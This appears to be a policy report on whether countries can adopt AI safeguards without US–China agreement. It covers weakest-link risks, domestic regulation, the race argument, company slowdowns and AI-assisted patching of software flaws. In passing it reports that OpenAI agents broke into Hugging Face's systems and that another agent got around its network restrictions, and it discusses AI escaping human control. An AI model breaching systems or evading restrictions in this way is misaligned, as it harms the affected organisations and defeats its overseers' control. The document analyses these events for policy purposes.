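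**Loss of control.** Learning how to keep an AI system under control is a best-shot good, since a method that works in one country can work in another, but getting every developer to use the method is a weakest-link problem, at least for systems that could spread. Similarly, one country developed the polio vaccines, but eradicating the disease requires success in every country. A national research programme can therefore be worthwhile on its own, even though its results fully protect the country only if foreign developers adopt them.

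Some Americans hope to avoid the weakest-link problem by getting far enough ahead to restrain everyone else. If that worked, only the leading country's care would matter. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a national project of this kind and rates its risks of both war and loss of control as high. Barnett and Scher, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that advanced AI is likely to escape control by default, which many experts would dispute. But even if they are wrong about that, a country racing to get ahead has less time to be careful, and its mistakes would affect everyone.

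Whether one country reduces the risk by slowing its AI development depends on where the danger comes from. If the first system to pass some level of capability could cause a worldwide catastrophe, the least restrained developer determines when that danger arrives. If three countries' efforts to slow down are rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, all three then get only the protection that an effort of 0.2 provides. If the danger instead grows with the total amount of AI development, each country's restraint reduces it a little.

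Other countries may cancel part of the benefit of a domestic pause. Barrett describes "trade leakage", in which a country cuts pollution, its industry's costs rise, and production moves to countries with looser rules. If a developer's customers and engineers moved abroad during a pause, the pause would reduce total development by less than the government intended. Barrett's later book *Why cooperate?* separates agreements on mutual restraint from weakest-link and summed efforts. Slowing AI development fits the mutual restraint category too, since it aims to get states to refrain from something they could profitably do.

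Barnett and Scher want a worldwide halt, with the legal and technical means to enforce it ready in advance. They also consider whether states could slow each other down by threatening to sabotage rival projects. This would need much less agreement, but they think it carries a high risk of war. It would work only while states could see what their rivals were building and interfere with it.

One country can pay for a vaccine or a software repair, but the research may fail. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because some weapons, including biological ones, appear much easier to make than to defend against. Their objection concerns how much protection even the most successful research can provide. It would apply just as strongly if every country contributed, so it does not show that a country should wait for others before starting the research.

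A company in one country can find a software flaw and publish a fix, but a hospital elsewhere remains exposed until its staff install it. A country with excellent researchers but poorly maintained hospital software would therefore help foreigners more than its own patients.

**Emergency response.** Local services handle most of the response to an incident, but they need to know what they are dealing with. During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, Chinese authorities kept the first cases secret. Barrett notes that this prevented other countries from defending themselves, and that the international health rules of the time did not require China to report the disease. But even a prompt warning would be of little use to a country without an emergency service. Mengesha adds that organisations planning separately may duplicate each other's work or adopt incompatible procedures.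 Countries therefore have reason to compare plans, but each can write and rehearse its own in the meantime.

### How well the types fit real countries

The formulas treat all countries alike, but a country that can't build a dangerous model can't publish one either. The weakest link is therefore the least careful country among those that can build one. Suppose only one country can build a certain kind of model, and its effort to prevent release is 0.9. That country alone protects the whole world to that level. If a second country with an effort of 0.2 learns to build the same model, protection falls to 0.2, even if the first country's effort stays at 0.9.

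A safeguard that works regardless of what other countries do can stop doing so as AI capability spreads. A government that relies on controlling the release of models should expect that protection to run out, and use the time to strengthen defences that will still work afterwards. It would also be a mistake to dismiss release controls because they are temporary. A ban on publishing a new model may do a great deal of good while no foreign developer can match it, even if the same ban would be nearly useless two years later.

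Precautions also cost some countries more than others. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the baggage model to unequal participants and finds conditions for "tipping", in which action by some leads the rest to follow. In the two-country example, if controls cost the United States 6, it adopts them whatever China does. If they cost China 8, China adopts them once it knows that the United States has, so the United States can secure China's cooperation without a treaty by acting first. If they cost China 12, China does not follow, but the controls are still worthwhile for the United States.

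Countries with strong safeguards can sometimes pay to strengthen another country's weak ones. Barrett reports that eradicating smallpox took about $100 million in outside assistance and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. Such assistance works when a government lacks money or skill, but a rich country with advanced AI companies may have both and not believe that the danger is serious.

Such disagreements are a harder problem for the models, which assume that everyone knows the risks. In the baggage model, for example, each airline knows the exact probabilities and costs. Suppose instead that American officials put the probability of a catastrophe originating in their own country at 0.1, while Chinese officials put theirs at 0.02. Controls costing 8 look worthwhile to the Americans if China also adopts them. The Chinese would value the controls at 2 at most, so reassurance about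 American behaviour would not persuade them.

Uncertainty can prevent cooperation even when the parties agree that the danger is real. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* (2012), an account of a seminar by Barrett, attributes the weakness of climate pledges partly to the fact that nobody can know exactly where catastrophe begins. Countries that knew the threshold would have a strong reason to stay on the safe side of it. When they don't know it, each can hope that its own contribution won't make the difference. Mengesha cites experiments in which cooperative investment collapsed under such uncertainty, although the participants understood the stakes, and argues that AI safety has the same weakness. Nobody knows how capable a model must be before it becomes impossible to control, so a limit on capability may be especially hard to negotiate.

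Deliberate attackers complicate the calculation further, because they respond to defences. Varian considers a contest in which the defender and the attacker each choose how much effort to make. If defence takes few resources relative to what the defender stands to lose, the attacker gives up. If attack offers the better return, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker keeps attacking. A criminal gang may also move on to an easier target, so stronger defences in one country could lead to more attacks on its neighbours.

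### What this means for a national policy

A national AI policy usually contains several safeguards, and some depend on other countries more than others. A single bill might ban the publication of dangerous models, fund vaccine research and pay hospitals to keep working when their networks fail. How long the ban protects anyone depends on what foreign developers publish. The research can succeed with one country's money, and the hospitals need nothing from abroad. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether each safeguard should wait for China than whether the whole bill should.

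A weakest-link safeguard is also sometimes worth adopting without waiting for other countries. In the two-country example, controls on developers that cost 5 are worth adopting even next to a careless neighbour, because they remove the part of the danger that starts at home. A legislature could reasonably delay the publication ban if it expected an equivalent foreign model within weeks and thought the cost to its own companies too high. But if it made the whole bill conditional on a treaty, a dispute about publishing models would leave its hospitals without protection.

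## Rules for a country's own developers, and what they cost in competition

The European Union, China and several American states have passed binding rules for AI developers, and the US federal government has set up voluntary ones, all without waiting for a treaty between the United States and China. But a country that regulates only its own developers has to consider how much protection its rules provide when foreign companies aren't bound by them, and how much the rules put its own companies at a disadvantage.

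### What the rules require

Rules for frontier developers draw on four main duties. Under a testing duty, the developer or a government laboratory tries to make the model do something dangerous before release, such as plan a cyberattack, and the developer fixes what it can. A security duty requires the developer to protect the model's weights from theft. A reporting duty requires the developer to tell the authorities about an accident by a deadline, so that they can warn others. An audit duty requires the developer to have an outsider check whether it does what it claims.

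The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, keep them secure and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, but the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

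California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow their methods for assessing catastrophic risks and protecting unreleased model weights, but the state does not set the level of risk they may accept. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois also has a law on frontier developers. Congress could still weaken all these laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

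The federal government asks developers to cooperate but does not require it. Sheehan's *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) says that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary programme in which the government tests powerful new models 30 days before their public release. The order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits the American lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) says the order also disclaims any power to make developers get a licence or permit for a model.

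Experts disagreed about how much the order would achieve. In the collection *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues), Nitansha Bansal called it a landmark shift toward caution, while Steven Tiell thought it would leave a gap in AI governance. Agencies had until 1 August to design the testing programme (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). In August the White House met the major AI companies to clear up confusion about the rules. It kept the rulebook private, which displeased smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The secrecy may also lead Chinese officials to assume the worst.

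In September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes its four layers of control: each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, work with an external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

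None of the four layers is a report to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method. One company's audit may therefore be much stricter than another's. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be by early February 2027. The accord places no obligations on China, but because six competitors made the same promises on the same day, each risks less by keeping them.

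China has more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI. Sheehan considers the most important by far to be the 2023 regulation on generative AI, which covers systems that produce text, images and similar content. Companies must register their models with the government and test them before offering them to the public. The tests include thousands of questions on subjects from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and the model must give the "correct" answer to at least 90 percent. Companies screen their training data in a similar way.

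These tests mainly protect the Communist Party's control over information. A model could pass them and still help someone design a pathogen. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, covers a wider range of dangers, but it is guidance rather than law. Even its first version, in 2024, included the possibility that AI might escape human control.

| Rules | Who must follow them | Who checks the models | If a company refuses |
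|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models on the European market, wherever they are based | The company, and the AI Office if it chooses | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California and New York laws | Large frontier developers | Mainly the company | Civil penalties |
| US executive order | Nobody, since companies volunteer | The federal government | No penalty |
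| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | The company and an outside auditor | No legal penalty |
| China's generative AI regulation | Developers of models for the Chinese public | The company and the regulator | It may not offer the model to the public |

### Where the rules stop

A government can regulate a foreign developer that wants to sell in its market. The EU can fine a Chinese company that sells access to a model in Europe, for example. It has much less power over a company that publishes its model's weights and does no business in Europe. The AI Act covers the most capable open-weight models, but someone in Germany can download one from a server abroad, and the developer may have no European office or income that the EU could target.

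Copying creates another gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies can't currently stop a determined foreign state from stealing their weights. They put the companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, while keeping out the best-equipped state attackers would take level five. A competitor can also copy part of a model's ability without breaking in, by collecting the model's answers through ordinary paid access and training its own model on them, which is called distillation.

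Rules that take effect at release can also miss dangerous models inside a country. The OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased, so a test just before release would have come too late. To prevent such accidents, a government also has to cover companies' internal use of their models.

Two estimates suggest how long a restricted capability takes to become available elsewhere. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

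Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and a US rule keeps it from the public. If the lag holds, a foreign model of similar ability will be available between May and August, so the rule delays public access to that ability by four to seven months. Software companies can use that time to find and repair flaws if the developer gives them early access. If nobody does this, the rule only delays criminals' opportunity to exploit those flaws by a few months.

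The lag was observed in past models and could change. A particular dangerous skill may also spread faster or slower than general ability does. Restrictions could lengthen the lag, because competitors can't distil a model they can't access. China might also lengthen it by limiting foreign access to its best models, as its officials have discussed. But a lag of several months is short compared with the time it takes to replace a hospital's computers.

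### The race argument

Opponents of regulation argue that rules slow the country that adopts them and let a rival without them take the lead. Trump gave this reason in May 2026, when he cancelled an earlier version of the June order hours before he was due to sign it. Sheehan quotes him as saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". That version had a 90-day review period. According to Ferren, in *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, officials feared the review period would make American developers less competitive with China, and the signed order cut it to 30 days.

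Trump returned to the argument in September, after several AI executives called for a slowdown. He replied that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that he accepted that some guardrails might be possible but blamed the warnings on "negative forces". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its advantage over China under a moratorium, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a Global Times article that cites Reuters.

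Reports of Trump's speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in November differ on what kind of AI regulation he opposed. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist regulation". Only the second position would leave room for strict American rules. Trump's domestic policy fits both, since his order and the accord are voluntary.

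Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the race argument, give a careful account of it. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the best humans in every kind of mental work. The argument makes four assumptions:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it while rivals have nothing comparable will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country.
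3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing to build AGI, or probably will.

If all four are true, a country should avoid slowing its own developers and should try to slow its rival's. The Trump administration has done some of both by keeping its domestic rules voluntary and tightening its chip export controls.

Three further claims strengthen the case against such rules. Delay postpones the large benefits AI could bring, such as cures for diseases. Safety researchers may need the most advanced models to learn how to control them, so slower development could also slow safety research. And if AI systems begin to do AI research themselves, a small lead could quickly grow into a very large one. On this view, a rule that delays developers by two months could decide who wins. Losing this way would especially worry a country that cares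 about safety, because its caution would have given control of the technology to someone less careful.

American companies gain from this argument, though it could still be correct. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to a 2017 Chinese plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and describes how industry has since used those fears to oppose regulation.

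### How much a lead is worth

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, replies on grounds of national security. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He says this belief depends on three assumptions, all of which he thinks are false: that a lead will last, that rules slow innovation, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes the country more secure.

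Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, as evidence that a lead won't last. The percentages don't show how many months behind China was, and the gap can widen again. Sheehan thinks American companies have since regained some of their advantage because they have more money and computing power. Still, the lags of four to seven months suggest that leads remain short. That weakens the case for giving up safety rules to protect a lead, but it also weakens the case for rules that restrict access, since foreign developers match the restricted systems just as quickly.

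Abiri's evidence that rules help innovation is less convincing. He cites a study in which financial technology companies raised 15 percent more money after joining a "regulatory sandbox", which lets a company try out a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The result suggests that investors like helpful regulators, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a mandatory test that delays a new AI model. Clear rules may reduce uncertainty for investors, as Abiri argues, and still slow the company down.

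Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the race argument with a series of payoff tables. In each table, two countries choose whether to race or hold back, and each outcome has a score for how good it is for the country making the choice.

| Version of the game | Both hold back | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The race argument | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
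| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that a lead brings dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first version is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

The score for a mutual race falls to 1 in the second version because racing makes several catastrophes more likely. For example, developers have less time to make their systems controllable, and a country that expects to lose the race might start a war to avoid losing. The lower score makes a mutual race less attractive to both countries, but each still does better by racing.

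The third version lowers the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead is enough to dominate a rival, who might also steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the rival does, because a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

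That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because racing still scores 1 and holding back scores 0 if the rival races, while both score 3 if the rival doesn't. A government that couldn't influence its rival would lose nothing by racing and might gain, so these scores alone give it no reason to hold back.

Their case therefore depends on the claim that restraint by one country makes the other much less likely to race. Let *a* be the probability that the rival races if this country does, and *b* the probability that it races if this country holds back. The expected score is 3(1 − *a*) + *a*, or 3 − 2*a*, for racing and 3(1 − *b*), or 3 − 3*b*, for holding back. Holding back is better when *b* is less than two-thirds of *a*. If the rival is 90 percent likely to race when this country races, restraint has to bring that probability below 60 percent.

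Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their scores matters, but the 60 percent figure depends on their exact values. If a mutual race scores 2, restraint has to bring the probability that the rival races below 30 percent, but if it scores 0.5, anything below 75 percent is enough. Someone who thinks a race would be disastrous therefore needs less confidence that the rival will hold back.

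The score of zero for letting the rival race alone is also questionable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, in which case a mutual race might deserve a lower score than losing. But an uncontrollable AI system built by a lone racer would threaten everyone too, so the score for letting the rival race alone would also have to fall. The comparison then depends on how much danger a second racing country adds. It could add a lot, because a developer with no close competitor can take more time.

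Whether American restraint would change China's behaviour is uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and many of the best models were open-weight. By July 2026 Sheehan was describing an "accelerating race". If Chinese companies are trying to catch up, as Chan believes, an American slowdown might at first help them do so. The payoff tables are a good argument for trying to influence China through negotiation, but a much weaker one for holding back alone and hoping China follows.

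They also offer only two choices, racing and holding back. A country that makes its developers spend 30 days on tests is still racing, and most rules governments have adopted are similarly modest.

### What China's rules cost its industry

China has regulated its AI companies more heavily than the United States has, so its experience provides some evidence of how regulation affects competitiveness. Sheehan says that China regulated in a way that "didn't dramatically slow down innovation". However, because of the rules, some companies waited several months for permission to release their first models, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. China's best models were already far behind American ones when the regulation took effect in 2023. By early 2025 the developer DeepSeek had released a model good enough that American technology shares lost hundreds of billions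 of dollars in value.

Sheehan thinks money, researchers and computing power matter much more than policy, and he doesn't claim that regulation caused this recovery. He points to China's plentiful talent and some large technology companies, but he also credits the way China regulated. The government issued narrow rules one at a time, left many details to technical standards that companies helped write, and learned from frequent meetings with developers. Enforcement became faster and more reasonable as officials came to understand the technology.

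Nobody knows how Chinese companies would have done without the rules, so they may have caught up despite a real handicap. The rules probably held them back less than the same rules would hold back American companies. ChatGPT and other leading American chatbots are not officially available in mainland China, so a Chinese company waiting for approval was not losing domestic customers to OpenAI, and all its local competitors faced the same tests. An American developer sells around the world and could lose foreign customers during a delay.

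The effect of rules on competitiveness also depends on what they restrict. Chinese regulators check what a model says about politics, but they don't limit how capable it may become. China's experience is therefore good evidence that a country can require registration and testing before release and still produce competitive models, but it isn't evidence about the effects of a pause in training.

China's willingness to regulate may also depend on how well it thinks it is doing. Singer and Sheehan (2025) find in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy has moved back and forth between control and growth as the country's view of its own technological position has changed. American progress may therefore influence Chinese rules even though no treaty links them. If the United States pulled further ahead, China might relax its rules to catch up.

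### Cheap rules and costly ones

How much a rule hurts a country's competitive position depends on what it slows down. If a country whose developers are four months ahead delays every public release by 30 days, its lead in public products falls to about three months and stays there, because each new model is late by the same amount. A 90-day delay reduces the lead to about one month, which helps explain why the Trump administration preferred the shorter period. Developers can keep training their next models while the tests run, so their lead in research need not shrink under either delay.

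A rule that slows research itself reduces a country's lead more, because the losses add up. If the rule makes the country's developers progress 10 percent more slowly than their rivals, they lose 1.2 months of their lead every year, and their four-month lead is gone in a little over three years. If a rule stops training altogether, the lead is gone in four months.

The least burdensome rules barely slow development. Reporting an accident within 15 days takes some staff time. An audit costs money, but it can run alongside other work. Better security for model weights is more expensive and may inconvenience researchers, but it makes it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing them, so even someone who fully accepts the race argument has reason to want it.

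Whether a costlier rule is worth adopting can depend on what the rival does. Suppose a testing rule prevents 4 units of expected harm each year. If the rival adopts a similar rule, domestic companies lose few customers and the cost is 2, so the country gains 2. If the rival doesn't, the cost is 5 and the country loses 1. A government that is unsure what the rival will do should therefore adopt the rule if the chance of the rival adopting a similar one is above one in three.

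Instead of adopting the whole rule or waiting, the government could shorten the tests or limit them to the most dangerous capabilities, which might bring the cost of acting alone below 4. It could also adopt the rule for a fixed period and invite the rival to match it. Each year that the rival matches the rule gains 2, enough to offset two years of acting alone. A fixed period makes sense only if adopting the rule first might persuade the rival, or if the government needs time to find out what the rival intends.

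### Slowing down

Slowdowns are the clearest case in which how much a safeguard hurts a developer competitively depends on its rivals, and AI companies have said so openly. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments. It had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

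The idea of a collective slowdown gained support over the following months. In June and July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require developers to slow down on purpose. The employees said so in a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) write in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that these statements got some coverage in China but no official response.

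Beijing responded to "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. The essay proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

Amodei also wrote that the United States could slow down only as far as its lead over "authoritarian regimes" allowed. On this view, a country that is six months ahead can use three of those months for safety and still be in front, but it can't use them again in the next emergency. To extend the American lead, he called for stricter controls on chip exports to China and action against Chinese distillation of American models.

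China's Foreign Ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and Global Times called it a "Cold War script". China Daily, another state newspaper, objected to the American habit of treating AI as a contest with a single winner. Chinese experts quoted by Qi thought that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to hold China back.

Sheehan and Zhuang caution against reading this as a rejection of any slowdown. The official attacks mostly concerned how Amodei had described China, and Sheehan and Zhuang think the party will always answer such criticism before it considers a proposal. They found the wider Chinese technology and policy community sceptical about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown would work, but not closed to the idea. In private conversations, some influential Chinese policy specialists said they were increasingly concerned about the dangers of advanced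 AI and interested in slowing down as one possible response. These conversations are limited evidence of what the leadership would accept, but they are a reason not to treat the matter as settled.

The demand for tighter export controls is a serious weakness in Amodei's plan as a basis for agreement, because China would have to cooperate with a country that is trying to increase its lead over China. The controls might give the United States more time to be careful, but they might also make Chinese leaders less willing to slow down. If the United States wants both the extra time and a Chinese slowdown, it would probably do better to propose a slowdown separately from its chip policy.

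Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, summarises an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds something it can't control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The conclusion doesn't follow for short slowdowns, because a country with a lead of several months would still be ahead after losing a few weeks. The conclusion is much more plausible for a pause of a year or two, which would use up any lead that current estimates suggest.

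In the summer and autumn of 2026, two American companies paused some of their work without a promise from China. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got around its network restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved a model planned for release in October.

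These decisions show that a company can slow down even if China doesn't. They are much weaker evidence that a company or country could sustain a long pause. The August pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Both companies' agents had just broken into other organisations' systems, so the companies had legal and commercial reasons to pause that had little to do with the public good. They also paused at about the same time, which reduced the risk that either would fall behind its closest American competitor.

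OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. That condition depends on OpenAI's own work, not on what a rival does. A government could put a similar condition into law by requiring a company whose system has escaped its control to stop training until it fixes the cause. The country would lose little by acting alone if the repair took a few weeks. But if the repair took longer than the country's lead over its rival, the government would have to choose between accepting the danger and falling behind, unless it could persuade the rival to stop too.

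## Defences that work whoever built the AI

A government avoids that choice when it repairs hospital networks or stockpiles vaccines, because neither slows a developer down. These defences work against AI systems from any country, but they still depend partly on people and governments abroad. A hospital may run software that a volunteer abroad maintains, and a vaccine programme may start late if a foreign government hides an outbreak.

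### Finding flaws before attackers do

A software flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, for example to read patients' records or shut down a pump. To remove one, somebody has to find it, confirm that it is real and write a correction, called a patch. Every organisation that runs the software then has to install the patch.

AI has made finding software flaws much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair important software before equally capable models became widely available. According to Anthropic, Mythos had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

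In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, which would have taken a human expert an estimated 20 hours, according to TechTarget's *Health-ISAC*. The test is good evidence that a model can carry out a long attack without a person guiding each step. It is weaker evidence that a model could do the same to a well-defended company, whose security staff might notice the intruder and stop the attack partway through.

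Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 of these projects.

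| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Checked by security researchers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 14 percent of the serious flaws they knew about. Anthropic expected more patches soon because many reports were only weeks old, but it admitted that it was adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers. Some asked it to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so a volunteer who received ten at once and patched them one at a time would need 20 weeks. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) passed on to other open-source developers the total of 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 projects,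 or nearly six per project.

Companies fixing their own code were faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 flaws using a weaker model already on general sale. Anthropic doesn't say how serious those flaws were, but the contrast suggests that paid staff with authority over the code matter at least as much as access to the strongest model.

Later evidence was less favourable to the programme. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger in September. Anthropic counted 26,153 suspected flaws, of which its dashboard listed 421 as patched and its ledger only 202. Most had never been reported to a maintainer, so the fairer measure is the share of reported flaws that were patched, which was below one in five even by the dashboard's count. Claude had also rated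 91.5 percent of a group of flaws as serious, while the maintainers agreed on only 51.3 percent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data about software flaws, but the figures come from Anthropic's own records.

In November Anthropic (2026) lowered three of its totals, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers, after finding that many were duplicates.

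The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason for some secrecy, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered the record. But a fingerprint can't show that the flaw is real, so outsiders can't judge most of the results until they see the details.

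OpenAI has its own programme for defenders, called Daybreak. The public version of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses advanced cyber requests. When OpenAI announced the model, it said it planned to use Daybreak to widen access and loosen the restrictions. That would give more defenders better tools, but it would also give a dishonest participant more opportunity to misuse them. The plans don't show how many flaws Daybreak's users have repaired, which is the result that matters.

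### How long a target stays exposed

Early access helps only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable model. Let R be the time a target needs to complete its repairs and H the defenders' head start, both counted from the day the defenders get access. The target's exposure is then

E = max(0, R − H).

If a hospital needs six months to make its repairs and the head start is four months, attackers have two months to find and use flaws it hasn't fixed. If it needs only three months, its exposure is zero, and finishing even sooner wouldn't reduce it further.

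The table applies the rule to three imaginary targets:

| Target | Repair time | Exposure with a 1-month head start | With 4 months | With 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 1 month | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital | 6 months | 5 months | 2 months | 0 |
| Small water utility | 12 months | 11 months | 8 months | 5 months |

Finishing the hospital's repairs two months sooner would protect it as well as making the head start two months longer, but a government has much more influence over the repairs. A foreign developer can end the head start by publishing a comparable model, and the best open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026).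 A thief could end the head start even sooner. TechTarget mentions claims, without confirming them, that unauthorised people had already gained access to Mythos.

A government can also use the rule to decide which part of the repair to fund. Suppose a software company takes two weeks of the hospital's six months to write a patch, and the hospital takes the other five and a half months to test and install it. Writing the patch twice as fast would save one week, while testing and installing it twice as fast would save almost three months and eliminate the two months of exposure.

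The rule is too optimistic in one respect, because patches can help attackers. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the patch corrected. Researchers also usually publish the details of a flaw about 45 days after the patch comes out. A hospital that takes six months to install the patch is exposed for four and a half months to anyone who can read those details, even if no other developer ever matches Mythos.

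Attackers take advantage of delays in installing patches. The Hacker News' *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (2026) reports that in November attackers were using flaws the makers had already corrected. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies until 24 November to install the patches. CISA can give such orders to civilian federal agencies but not to a private hospital.

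The calculation also has to start again whenever a new model finds flaws that the last one missed. If better models arrive every four months and a utility takes a year to install patches, it never catches up. A government protects such operators for longer by paying for permanent staff and newer equipment than by paying for a single round of repairs.

### Operators that can't keep up

Hospitals and water utilities are slow to install patches because they often use old equipment, can't easily turn it off and have few security specialists. Health-ISAC, through which American health companies share warnings about cyberattacks, expects tools like Mythos to spread worldwide by late 2026. Glasswing added about 150 organisations in June, including some in healthcare and energy, but a list of flaws is of little use to an operator with nobody to fix them. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular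 told Help Net Security that companies unable to handle the volume of warnings would end up with "a giant backlog".

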